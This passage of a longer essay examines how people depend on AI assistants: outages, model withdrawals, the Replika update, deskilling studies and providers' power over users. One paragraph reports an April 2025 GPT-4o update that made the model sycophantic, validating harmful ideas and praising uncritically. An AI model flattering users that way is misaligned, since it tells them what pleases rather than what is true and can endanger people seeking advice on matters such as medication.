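The copywriter who keeps a rival service as a backup could have lost both that morning. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, makes the same point about businesses that plan to switch models when one fails. A second subscription offers less protection if the services' failures are connected. If ChatGPT is down 0.36% of the time and Claude 0.6%, and their failures are independent, both should be down together for less than three minutes in 90 days. The overlap on 3 September lasted about ten times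 as long. One overlap can't show that the failures were connected, but it is a reason not to rely on the three-minute figure.

A small model that runs on the user's own phone or computer would be a more independent backup. It would give worse answers than the big cloud models, but a clumsy translation would be enough for the traveller at the pharmacy.

After the outage ended, people who controlled Codex from their phones might also have had to pair their devices again. An engineer can do this in a minute or two. But if a meal-planning assistant needed the same step, an older adult whose grandson had set it up might be without it until his next visit, even though the provider had recorded the incident as resolved.

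### What people do without an assistant

Reactions on social media were more dramatic than the outages. Miller (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users*, quotes someone on X who thought the panic showed "how much we've stopped using our own brains." Posts like this come from people who choose to comment on outages, so they are a poor measure of how other people coped.

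In the South Korean diary study by Oh and colleagues, the ten participants were uncomfortable and frustrated during their four days without chatbots. They compared the experience to living without a dishwasher, a car or a familiar search engine. Several lowered their standards instead of spending more time. One graduate student, who always had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided that the emails didn't have to be perfect. Others found that doing the work themselves made its logic clearer and the result feel more like their own.

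Nothing in these accounts comes close to a threat to anyone's basic capabilities. However, the conditions were mild because participants had agreed to stop using AI, knew when the study would end and could leave at any time. A real outage comes without warning, perhaps an hour before a deadline, though it rarely lasts four days. The study is therefore better evidence of how people adapt to working without AI than of what happens when it suddenly fails.

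Economists and accounting researchers have used service interruptions as natural experiments. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao compared stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Trading volume fell during the outages, and it fell more for companies with recent news. This is good evidence that some investors were using ChatGPT and did not immediately replace it, but it doesn't show that the outages harmed them, since trading less may have left them with more money.

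OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT for about four weeks from the end of March 2023, after the country's data protection authority acted against the service. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting round the block rose at the same time.

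But Kreitmeir and Raschky got a different result when they extended the analysis to more than 36,000 users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. Quoting the 50% fall without this later result would be unwise. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so few people had had time to reorganise their work around it. A similar block today might do considerably more damage, or people might switch to a rival assistant within minutes.

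### When the assistant comes back different

In February 2023, Luka updated its AI companion app, Replika, to stop the companions from taking part in sexually explicit roleplay. The app still worked, and users kept the same companions, with the same names. But Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, reports that people who had talked to a companion for months or years described it as "cold", "distant" or "a different person".

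In research that Lange cites, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users perceived the companion as a different entity after the update, and that this perception predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the new version. Lange also describes a study by Hanson and Bolthouse of Reddit discussions about the update. Users there treated the missing features as part of who their companion was, and called the removal a betrayal. The Reddit study shows that the reaction could be intense, but not how the average user reacted, because people who post about a loss are likely to be those who feel it most.

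Luka restored the earlier version for existing users in March. Users could not have restored it themselves, because keeping the companion's name and the old conversations did not preserve the way it used to reply. An ordinary outage would have been easier on them, since the same companion would have returned.

An assistant's behaviour can also change gradually. During 2023 and 2024, Character.AI gradually tightened its content filters without notice, and characters that users had talked to for months became evasive or refused to discuss familiar topics. Such filters may well protect some users. But when a change is gradual, people have no obvious moment to complain, and some may wonder whether they are imagining it.

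In April 2025 an OpenAI update had the opposite effect, making GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more flattering. Lange reports that it validated harmful ideas and offered uncritical praise. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was "too sycophantic" and reversed the update within days. Replika's users noticed immediately when their companion became colder, because it hurt them, but people are less likely to object to an assistant that becomes more agreeable. Someone who asked whether to stop taking their medication and got an enthusiastic yes might have taken the answer as a sign that the assistant finally understood them.

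Updates can also make a user's well-calibrated trust inaccurate. Suppose the visually impaired user has learned over a year that their navigation assistant misdescribes one junction in 200, mostly in the rain, so they take extra care in wet weather. After an update, it makes mistakes at different junctions, or more often, or in sunshine. The user's precautions no longer match the assistant's faults, so they are now overreliant even though their behaviour hasn't changed, and they will probably find out only after some mistakes.

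An assistant can get worse without its provider realising at first. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that users began complaining in early August, but their complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation only when the complaints became more frequent and persistent late in the month. Anthropic needed weeks even with feedback from all its users, so a person with one account and no record of earlier answers has little chance of spotting such a decline.

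Lange mainly objects to the provider's power to rewrite a companion without being accountable to the user. These bugs show that users can suffer the same kind of harm even when nobody chose the change.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice. Many users protested, some because they preferred the older model for creative work and others because they were attached to its warmth. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again, but only to paying subscribers, so free users who could not afford a subscription still had no access to it.

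In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, this time giving users about two weeks' notice. The company explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. The percentage also doesn't measure how much each of them would lose. Users who kept choosing GPT-4o through several newer releases were probably more likely than others to find that the newer models couldn't replace it.

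The newer models were a good substitute for most practical purposes. Users kept their accounts and past conversations, and someone who used GPT-4o to draft business letters could spend the two weeks' notice trying the same letters on its successor. Such notice is much less helpful to someone who valued the model's manner, because nothing they did in those two weeks could preserve it.

In London and Heidari's terms, how serious that loss was depends on whether talking to this particular model was part of the person's considered values or only something they liked. Other people would find it hard to tell which, and the person may too. A user might miss GPT-4o badly for a month and later be glad to have spent the time with friends instead. Another user might have had few other conversations, so the withdrawal could have affected their basic capability for affiliation.

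### An implant whose maker stopped supporting it

An example from outside AI of a service that supplied a bodily function is the Argus II, a retinal implant made by the American company Second Sight. A camera on a pair of glasses sends images to a processing unit worn on the body, which passes signals to electrodes in the eye. This lets people blinded by certain retinal diseases perceive flashes and rough shapes, sometimes well enough to make out a doorway or a kerb.

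Second Sight stopped making the Argus II retinal implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. In *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2022), the journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported that more than 350 people worldwide had the company's implants, and that patients had not been properly told what was happening. Jeroen Perk, a user in the Netherlands, broke his processing unit and could not get a new one from Second Sight, but eventually found a replacement through his own contacts. Another user, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan. An MRI can be unsafe with an implant, and his doctors could not get the guidance they needed from the company, so they used a different type of scan.

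Perk underwent surgery and months of practice to use his implant, and when it failed he was blind again. Doerr was in some respects worse off than before he had his. A user can delete an abandoned app, but Doerr's implant was still in his eye and complicated his medical care.

AI assistants are also usually easier to replace. If an app that describes photos to blind people shuts down, its users can install another on the same phone the same day. The new app may be worse and take some getting used to, but switching doesn't require surgery. The Second Sight case is therefore weak evidence of how often the end of an AI service would be a disaster. It does show how bad things can get when only one company can maintain a device on which a person's sight depends. The comparison will become more pressing if developers build assistants into hearing aids, wheelchairs or other equipment that users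 can't easily replace.

### When an outage is more than an inconvenience

Most outages are nothing like this, and one could reasonably object that "high-stakes" is too strong a term for a few hours without a chatbot. An entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, supports this objection. *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) classifies a Claude outage in July 2026 as a limited incident, with no reported injury, violation of rights or other significant harm, and describes Claude as a commercial service rather than critical infrastructure.

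Such a record would not include an older adult who ate crackers for dinner because her meal planner was down, so the absence of reported harm is weaker evidence than it looks. But the objection still holds for most people. The diary participants sent clumsier emails, the Italian programmers apparently adjusted within days, and on 3 September the main effect seems to have been slower work that morning. This is consistent with London and Heidari's argument, which covers only functions that are critical to a person's freedom or life plan.

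Whether an outage is critical depends on how long it lasts compared with how long the user can wait. The traveller whose son has an allergic reaction needs a translator for about half an hour. If the service fails during that half-hour, its 99.6% availability over the quarter does not help her. Uptime statistics measure only the length of the outage.

Even an urgent need is manageable if something else can meet it. The pharmacy might have a telephone interpreter, or the traveller might have downloaded an offline dictionary. Perk's need was less urgent than the traveller's, since he could get through a day without the implant, but his loss was serious because no other product would work with the electrodes in his eye.

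An AI assistant often has no ready substitute because of the information it has about its user. Suppose the small-business owner's account is banned by mistake. The owner can switch to an equally capable assistant within minutes, but it won't have a record of which customers pay late, why the booking software has an odd workaround, or what the owner promised a supplier in March, so getting the business running normally may still take weeks.

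An outage can also lead to errors when the replacement assistant lacks context. Over a year, the older adult's planner has stored which foods clash with her medication, what she can chew and what is already in the cupboard. If her daughter sets her up with a different planner for the weekend, it will produce confident-sounding menus without any of that information. She would have been safer eating tinned soup and using no planner at all. A simple remedy in this case is to keep a sheet of paper on the fridge listing her medicines and the foods to avoid. She needs the list before the planner fails, but she is unlikely to write it while the planner keeps track of everything for her.

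With enough notice, even a permanent closure can do less harm than a short outage. If the business owner had six months to export the records and train a new assistant, the closure might mean a few afternoons of tedious work, whereas the traveller could lose far more from a half-hour outage.

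## Losing the skills and services that would serve as a fallback

A three-day outage can do more harm in the fifth year of relying on an assistant than in the first. In London and Heidari's model, an outage removes the assistant from a person's resources, so what she can still do depends on her personal characteristics, *c*, and on social conditions, *s*. Both may have got worse by the fifth year. She may have forgotten how to do what the assistant did for her, and the people who used to do it for others may have found different work.

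London and Heidari explain how practice changes *c*. A student learning to read a second language practises putting letters together into words, and after enough repetition, reading becomes one of the student's own characteristics. Handing a task to an assistant means giving up that repetition. Someone who could already do the task may slowly lose the skill, and someone who never could will not gain it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), an article on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill a learner once had. It describes this as the easier problem to fix in principle, because the learner can take up the practice again. But if the older adult with the meal planner has a declining memory, she may be unable to relearn at 80 what she stopped doing at 75.

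### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants, where operators mostly watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice after taking over. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from clumsy corrections. Because operators take over only when something is wrong, they also need more skill than usual.

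Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people recall most easily what they use often. In 1983, many of the people supervising automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge noted a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which the next generation would never have had. She concluded that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training", because a reliable plant doesn't give its operators the daily practice that an unreliable one does.

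This doesn't mean that people would be better off with unreliable assistants. Suppose a provider cuts outages from ten a year to one. The total harm falls unless the remaining outage is at least ten times as harmful as each of the ten was. It falls for a user who would eat tinned soup during any outage. But another user may have forgotten how to cook and lost touch with the neighbour who used to help. For that user, the one outage could mean a week without proper meals, which may well be worse than ten minor nuisances.

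Later experiments support part of Bainbridge's argument. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better while it worked (average correlation 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse when it broke down and they had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine of the experiments). The second effect was much stronger when the automation chose an action as well as analysing information, although only two experiments tested this. By analogy, someone whose assistant lists the bills due may cope better with an outage than someone whose assistant also decides which to pay.

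However, these experiments were too short for anyone to forget a skill. The participants seem to have struggled largely because they lost track of what the system was doing, so the results support Bainbridge's claims about sudden takeovers more than her claims about skills decaying over years. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in complex real systems.

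### Experienced doctors after AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to detect such growths, and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who averaged almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

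A fall of this size within three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but it may have other causes. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the extra work may explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients differed between the two periods, that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. But the association with AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

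In the same study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already suffered. But busier days or different patients could also have lowered detection in all colonoscopies that winter, with or without AI.

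A much longer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's detection rate without AI changed significantly.

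The Polish study measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may occur during a period of AI use and then fade. If so, it would matter more in a sudden outage, when people are still used to having help, than after a permanent closure, when they have time to recover. The Norwegian result is also less informative about the newer doctors. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and because all seven were still learning, a steady rate could mean they improved less than they otherwise would have.

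*Augmentation or erosion?* searched for evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only the Polish study. The case that AI erodes established skills therefore rests heavily on one contested result from a three-month period, and the Norwegian trial is evidence against a lasting effect.

### Learning with an assistant

The evidence is stronger that people fail to acquire a skill when an assistant does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave programmers tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and that those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz after the tasks. They also did not finish significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored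 below 40%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been more curious or able. The study also had no later test to show whether those who scored lower would have caught up.

School mathematics shows a similar pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students without it, but 17% worse in an exam that everyone took unaided. ScienceAlert describes the longest follow-up among these experiments, in which André Barcaui let half of 120 university students use ChatGPT for an assignment about AI and gave all of them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users averaged 5.75 out of 10, and the others 6.85.

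Even a few minutes of AI help can affect how well people work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the larger of two experiments on fractions, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for 11 problems and then lost it without warning, much as in an outage. That group solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked without AI throughout. The first experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but the way the researchers excluded weaker participants may have inflated it.

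Most of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved only 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. As in the programming trial, participants chose how to use the AI. The experiment took about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget fractions, so it probably measured missed practice and lower motivation more than a lost skill. Participants also knew there was no penalty for wrong answers, so they had less reason to keep trying than someone who has to make dinner.

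Not every experiment finds a loss. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 5.1 points higher a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, and they most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts. Those who mainly had it write for them produced better essays at the time, but the improvement disappeared when they had to write without AI.

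These results conflict less than they seem to, because explanations can help someone understand gene editing, but a programmer has to practice debugging to learn it. Even in the undergraduate study, students kept little benefit from work ChatGPT had done for them. None of the experiments can show what happens to somebody who hands over the same task every day for five years.

### When human services shrink

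People can also fall back on help from others, but that help can disappear even for someone who has never used an assistant. Suppose a programme that helps visually impaired people find their way around a city needs its 40 participants a year to keep its trainer. If thirty of them switch to a navigation assistant, the programme closes, and the ten who wanted a human trainer may have to rely on an assistant too.

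London and Heidari's model covers people who never use a system, but its conditions for morally permissible interactions are hard to apply here. Each person's switch made almost no difference to the programme, and the provider only offered them something they preferred. Judged one at a time, none of the 30 decisions clearly took away anyone's real freedom, although together they may have left some of the ten below the minimum.

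A human service can shrink without harming the people who use it. If a bank's chatbot answers the easy questions, a smaller call-centre staff might serve the remaining callers just as well. But if an assistant that pays a man's bills without his knowledge sends his rent to the wrong account, he needs to reach somebody at the bank. Whether he has lost a fallback depends on how long he has to wait and whether the bank still lets him speak to a person.

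Human services can also shrink because fewer people learn to provide them. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers are especially exposed because they build their skills mainly through paid work and have little access to mentoring. The copywriter with 15 years' experience can write an advertisement when her assistant is down, but a beginner whose clients only want someone to check AI drafts may never learn to write one. If this happens to enough beginners, a business that wants a human copywriter in 20 years may struggle to find a good one, even if it has never used AI.

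Early signs of this have appeared in programming, although the cause is uncertain. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that computer science enrolment in four-year US degree programmes fell by 8.1% in 2025–26, the steepest fall of any field. Students may be responding to a poor job market that AI only partly explains, and even the smaller intake will produce many programmers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that existing data cannot show whether AI is eroding skill formation across a whole population. Usage records don't show what people could do without AI. Controlled studies measure this better, but only in narrow groups.

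### Skills that nobody misses

People have lost many skills to machines without much regret. Most of us have become worse at mental arithmetic since we started carrying calculators, and it is hard to name anyone who suffered for it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the limited evidence that AI causes deskilling with a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite.

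The objection is right about many skills. A skill still matters if people would need it when the tool fails, or to notice that the tool has failed. Forgetting long multiplication does little harm, because calculators rarely fail and there is usually another one within reach. But it is still worth being able to estimate, because a shopper charged £480 for £48 of groceries needs a rough sense of the right total to notice the mistake.

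Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe a taxi driver who navigates a city very competently with an AI-powered app but could barely do so without it. If the app stops working, she can install another or lose a day's fares. A mistake by the app may be harder to notice, because she follows it instead of the street signs, from which she could see that she had gone wrong. The app may also make her a safer driver by warning her about speed limits, so relying on it could still be worthwhile.

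Programmers often need the same skills to repair a program themselves as to spot a flaw in an assistant's code, and practice can often preserve those skills. Shen and Tamkin found that using AI impaired two of them, reading and debugging code. Anthropic, which published the trial, similarly says that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high. The older adult also needs to know which foods clash with her medication, both to manage without the assistant and to notice its mistakes, but practice may not preserve that knowledge for her.

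A fallback depends on the skills of whoever would step in if the assistant failed. Airline passengers don't need to know how to fly, as long as the pilots do. Similarly, whether an older adult can still cook matters less if her daughter can cook and lives nearby.

The test also leaves out some reasons to keep a skill. A keen cook may value cooking as part of a good life, whether or not the meal planner ever fails. Other skills matter because people need them to learn more advanced ones. According to The Decoder, Liu and colleagues say that fractions and reading comprehension are prerequisites for algebra and critical thinking. An adult who forgets fractions loses little, but a child who never learns them may be unable to learn algebra.

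### Designs that kept people in practice

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impossible. Since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because controls that compensate for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to correct.

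The small-business owner could do something similar by handling a week's orders and invoices without AI every few months. This would keep the owner in practice and show which customer records exist only in the assistant's memory. It would take some time, but much less than finding this out during an outage.

An assistant's design can also determine how much practice people get. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes a 12-week home training course for 216 chess club members. Some could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked, and others got tips automatically at key moments. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the first group improved by 30% and the second by 64%. Both groups had AI help, so the comparison doesn't show how either would have done without it. But it suggests that the same tutor can teach people much more if it doesn't help every time they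 ask.

According to INSEAD Knowledge, the players who could ask for help knew they were relying on it too much, yet they used it more and more as the course went on. Telling users that they are losing practice may therefore not change what they do. In Bastani and colleagues' mathematics trial, another group of students used a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Liu and colleagues report that this partly reduced the harm to the students' later unaided work.

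These designs suit people who want to learn, but they are less suitable for someone who needs to cross a road or eat dinner tonight. A visually impaired person who asks which way to turn should get an answer rather than a hint. For these users, the fallback will usually have to be another person or service, and somebody has to keep paying for it even if few people normally use it.

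## The provider's power over dependent users and its duties to them

Some of an assistant's faults are accidents, and others result from the provider's decisions. If a navigation app stops working at a busy junction, a visually impaired user is stuck whether the cause was a bug or the provider's choice to drop the feature. But the provider also wants the bug fixed, whereas it dropped the feature for its own reasons and could have chosen otherwise. Better engineering makes bugs rarer, but it doesn't stop a provider from dropping features or raising prices.

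### How dependence becomes leverage

Price is the simplest case. Suppose, with invented figures, that the older adult pays £20 a month for her meal planner and her only substitute is a paid carer at £300 a month. The provider could raise its price to almost £300 before leaving would save her money. The copywriter might leave at £25, because a rival service costs £20. The small-business owner falls between them. If teaching a new assistant about the business would take £1,200 worth of work, the provider could charge up to £100 a month more than its rivals for a year before switching would have saved the owner money.

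When everyone pays the same subscription price, the copywriter's readiness to leave also protects the older adult, but only while the provider can't or won't treat the two differently. If an assistant stores a year of someone's conversations, its provider has good evidence of whether that person has a daughter nearby or nobody at all.

A provider can also ask for data. London and Heidari point out that as more of social life moves online, some services become gateways that people have to use, and the firms that run them can demand more personal information by threatening to lock people out. A recruitment site, for example, might require sensitive details from anyone who wants to see its vacancies. They classify this as coercion, which they define as restricting someone's choices by force, or by a threat to make her worse off, without any independent right to do so. Because of that last condition,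 if a provider may close the meal planner whenever it likes, telling a user to share her medical records or lose the service is arguably just a hard bargain. It is more clearly coercion if the provider already owes her something.

A provider can profit from dependence without threatening anyone. London and Heidari say that a provider exploits a user when it steers her towards whatever benefits itself or a third party, without regard to her life plan. Their example is social media companies that gain from users' attention even when time online harms them. An arrangement with unfair terms may also be exploitative even if the user accepts it freely and knows all the facts. Philosophers disagree about what makes terms fair. Alan Wertheimer compares them with the division of gains that an ideal market would produce, while Angela Ballantyne would give the largest share to the worse-off party if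 that party is badly off. A planner at £290 would probably fail both tests, even though the older adult would still save £10 by keeping it.

Users may find slanted advice the hardest to notice. A planner could favour the products of a supermarket that pays the provider, and a user who can't judge menus for herself wouldn't know. London and Heidari also warn that companies can obscure how their systems work to keep people from leaving and solving the problem another way. An older adult who asks her planner whether anyone nearby delivers hot meals is, in effect, asking the provider about a competitor. These are things companies could do, and London and Heidari give no figures on how often they do them.

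### Two accounts of domination

London and Heidari regard these wrongs as forms of domination. In their account, the dominating party has so much power over a person's information or circumstances that it can get her to choose what it wants, whatever her own values. They call domination the antithesis of assistance, in which the helper shares the person's goals out of concern for her. The dominating party may want something other than money, as when someone who controls what a social media platform displays uses that control to build support for a political movement.

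The republican account, named after the Roman republic and not the American party, requires less. Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* explains it by comparing three philosophical views of what makes a choice free. For Thomas Hobbes, a person is unfree only if something blocks the option she prefers. Isaiah Berlin objected that this implies, absurdly, that a prisoner could free himself by coming to like prison. Berlin compared options to doors and required every door to be open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close a door at will, because anyone who went through it would then need the doorkeeper's permission. He calls this power "standby" control, and the doorkeeper has it even if he never uses it.

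Pettit recognises three ways of interfering with an option: removing it, replacing it with a more burdensome version, and misrepresenting it. A provider could interfere with the older adult's options in any of these ways, by closing the planner, raising its price or slanting its advice.

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies the republican account to advertising and social media algorithms and to the companies behind them. On the definition he uses, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. One of his examples is a man who changes his behaviour although nobody has interfered with him. He shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements on other devices might give the surprise away.

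Hamilton adds that interference is unjust only when it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. A routing error that blocks ChatGPT for half an hour is therefore not domination, though OpenAI's power to block the same people on purpose might be. This distinction lets republicans explain why a decision and an accident with the same effect can call for different complaints.

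### A provider that never misbehaves

The two accounts lead to different conclusions when a provider has power over its users and treats them well. Suppose the company behind the meal planner has charged a fair price for ten years, kept users' data private and never slanted a menu. The older adult has no daughter or neighbour to help, and no other product suits her. The company could raise the price or close the service at any time, and it would face no penalty from the law or from competitors.

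For Pettit, the company dominates the user even if it treats her well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that republicans think only outside checks can reduce domination, and that self-restraint by the powerful does not reduce it at all. So on their view, she would be no freer if the company sincerely promised to keep behaving well.

Whether the company dominates her is less clear on London and Heidari's account. Their definition concerns what she would choose if the company wanted it, so read literally, it might apply to the company even if the company never wants anything improper. But they also describe the dominating party as using its power and the dominated person as acting on someone else's goals, and neither is true here. The company also satisfies their two conditions for permissible interactions, because it hasn't taken away any of her options.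 The more natural reading is that the company is assisting her.

The republican verdict, unlike the other, takes into account that people who can't leave may change how they behave before anyone pressures them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to theories that count only actual or attempted interference as domination, which is that they would imply that a woman who avoids her husband's interference by placating him is not dominated. Similarly, the older adult might never dispute a wrong charge, for fear of losing her account. The company would have done nothing to cause this and might be horrified to learn of it.

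But on the republican account, domination can seem to be everywhere. Critics point out that a gentle caregiver who would never harm a patient still has the power to do so. By the same reasoning, a daughter who cooks for her mother would dominate her, because the daughter could stop coming. Republicans can reply that legal and social penalties count as outside checks. That reply works well for abuse, which the law punishes, but less well for a daughter who takes a job in another city.

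Pettit holds that someone who lacks the capacity to take an option is not even a candidate for freedom in that choice. Cognitive decline had taken away the older adult's ability to eat well at home. The planner restored it but gave the company control over whether she keeps it. Since she is still better off than she was before, the company's unchecked power is a poor reason for her to refuse the planner, but a much better reason for somebody to check the company.

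### Rewriting a companion from outside

The daughter and the company differ in another way. If the daughter stops coming, her mother can ask her why, and the daughter has to live with what this does to their relationship. Lange argues that the provider of an AI companion escapes this kind of accountability because it controls the relationship from outside. He sets out three conditions that friendships and other personal relationships normally meet:

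- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from within the relationship, and no outsider specifies it.
- **Non-control:** no outsider can unilaterally determine or change how either party responds.
- **Non-substitutability:** no outsider can replace one of the parties while the relationship formally continues.

Companions fail all three. The provider sets the companion's tone and limits and can change them overnight, as Replika's users found. It can also swap the underlying model while keeping the name and the old conversations. Lange contrasts the companion with a nanny. Parents decide her hours and duties and can dismiss her, but they can't change her temperament. If they dislike it, they have to hire someone else, and the child begins a new relationship.

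Lange calls the provider's position "unilateral relationship revision power". He illustrates it with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane knew of the arrangement, she would still be addressing Christian, who didn't write the words. Similarly, a user who tells her AI companion that the latest update hurt her is addressing something that didn't make the update.

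Lange objects to a provider keeping this power while designing its product to make users expect what they would expect of a friend, namely that it will be committed to them, safe to confide in, and answerable for how it treats them. He doesn't object to the power alone, since novelists have it over their characters.

The first concerns reliance. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Lange holds that someone who intentionally leads another person to form expectations, knowing that she will rely on them, takes on obligations concerning those expectations. A financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust can't escape these obligations by saying he never formally promised anything. If his firm scripted the personal touches and follow-up calls, the firm has obligations too. The companion's provider is in the firm's position because it designs the memory, warmth and attentive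 replies, knows that they produce reliance, and benefits from that reliance.

In the second part, the firm meets those obligations by giving notice of changes and compensating clients fairly, but it still builds deep personal reliance on advisers whom it can reassign at any moment. Lange thinks something is still wrong, because the firm has created an environment that justifies expectations its structure can't fulfil. On this view, the provider of an AI companion can commit the wrong without ever releasing a harmful update. He describes the wrong as pro tanto, meaning other considerations can outweigh it.

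Providers may reply that their terms of service disclose all this. Lange answers that the terms belong to a contract between a seller and a customer, while users' expectations arise from the conversations. An adviser's contract might state that no fiduciary relationship is intended, but that wouldn't undo what months of attentive conduct had created. He thinks users' knowledge that they are talking to an AI doesn't help providers either, because the product is designed to stop that knowledge from governing how users engage with it.

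This argument is convincing for small print, but less so for disclosure that the companion itself gives, in its usual friendly voice, before the user comes to rely on it. If it regularly told her that the company might change it or shut it down, she would have less reason to expect permanence. Lange's own first remedy supports this, because it requires a provider either to honor a line like "I'll always be here for you" or to design the companion not to say it. Disclosure may therefore help prevent an obligation from arising, even if it cannot cancel one that already exists.

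Lange accepts that the provider's control meets Pettit's conditions for domination, but his complaint is separate. If a provider had the same power but did nothing to cultivate the expectations of a personal relationship, it would still dominate its users, but it would not commit the wrong he describes.

### Tools, companions and daily needs

The meal planner might be that kind of product. Lange contrasts companions with office software, arguing that when office software fails, its users are disappointed but not wronged, because they expected it to work but never expected it to be committed to them. He extends his argument about companions to assistants with long memories that people depend on for months or years, if the design invites users to treat them as a counterpart. He also applies a weaker version to general-purpose chatbots whose providers foresee companion-like use and allow it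 to continue.

Manzini and colleagues argue that when people depend on assistants for essential everyday tasks or basic human needs, developers plausibly acquire more extensive duties than private companies usually have. They compare this to medicine and therapy, where practitioners owe a duty of care to vulnerable people. The moral reasons for that duty plausibly apply to AI developers too, they suggest, though they don't claim that the same rules apply directly. Developers may create this dependence unintentionally, but that doesn't excuse abandoning the people who depend on them.

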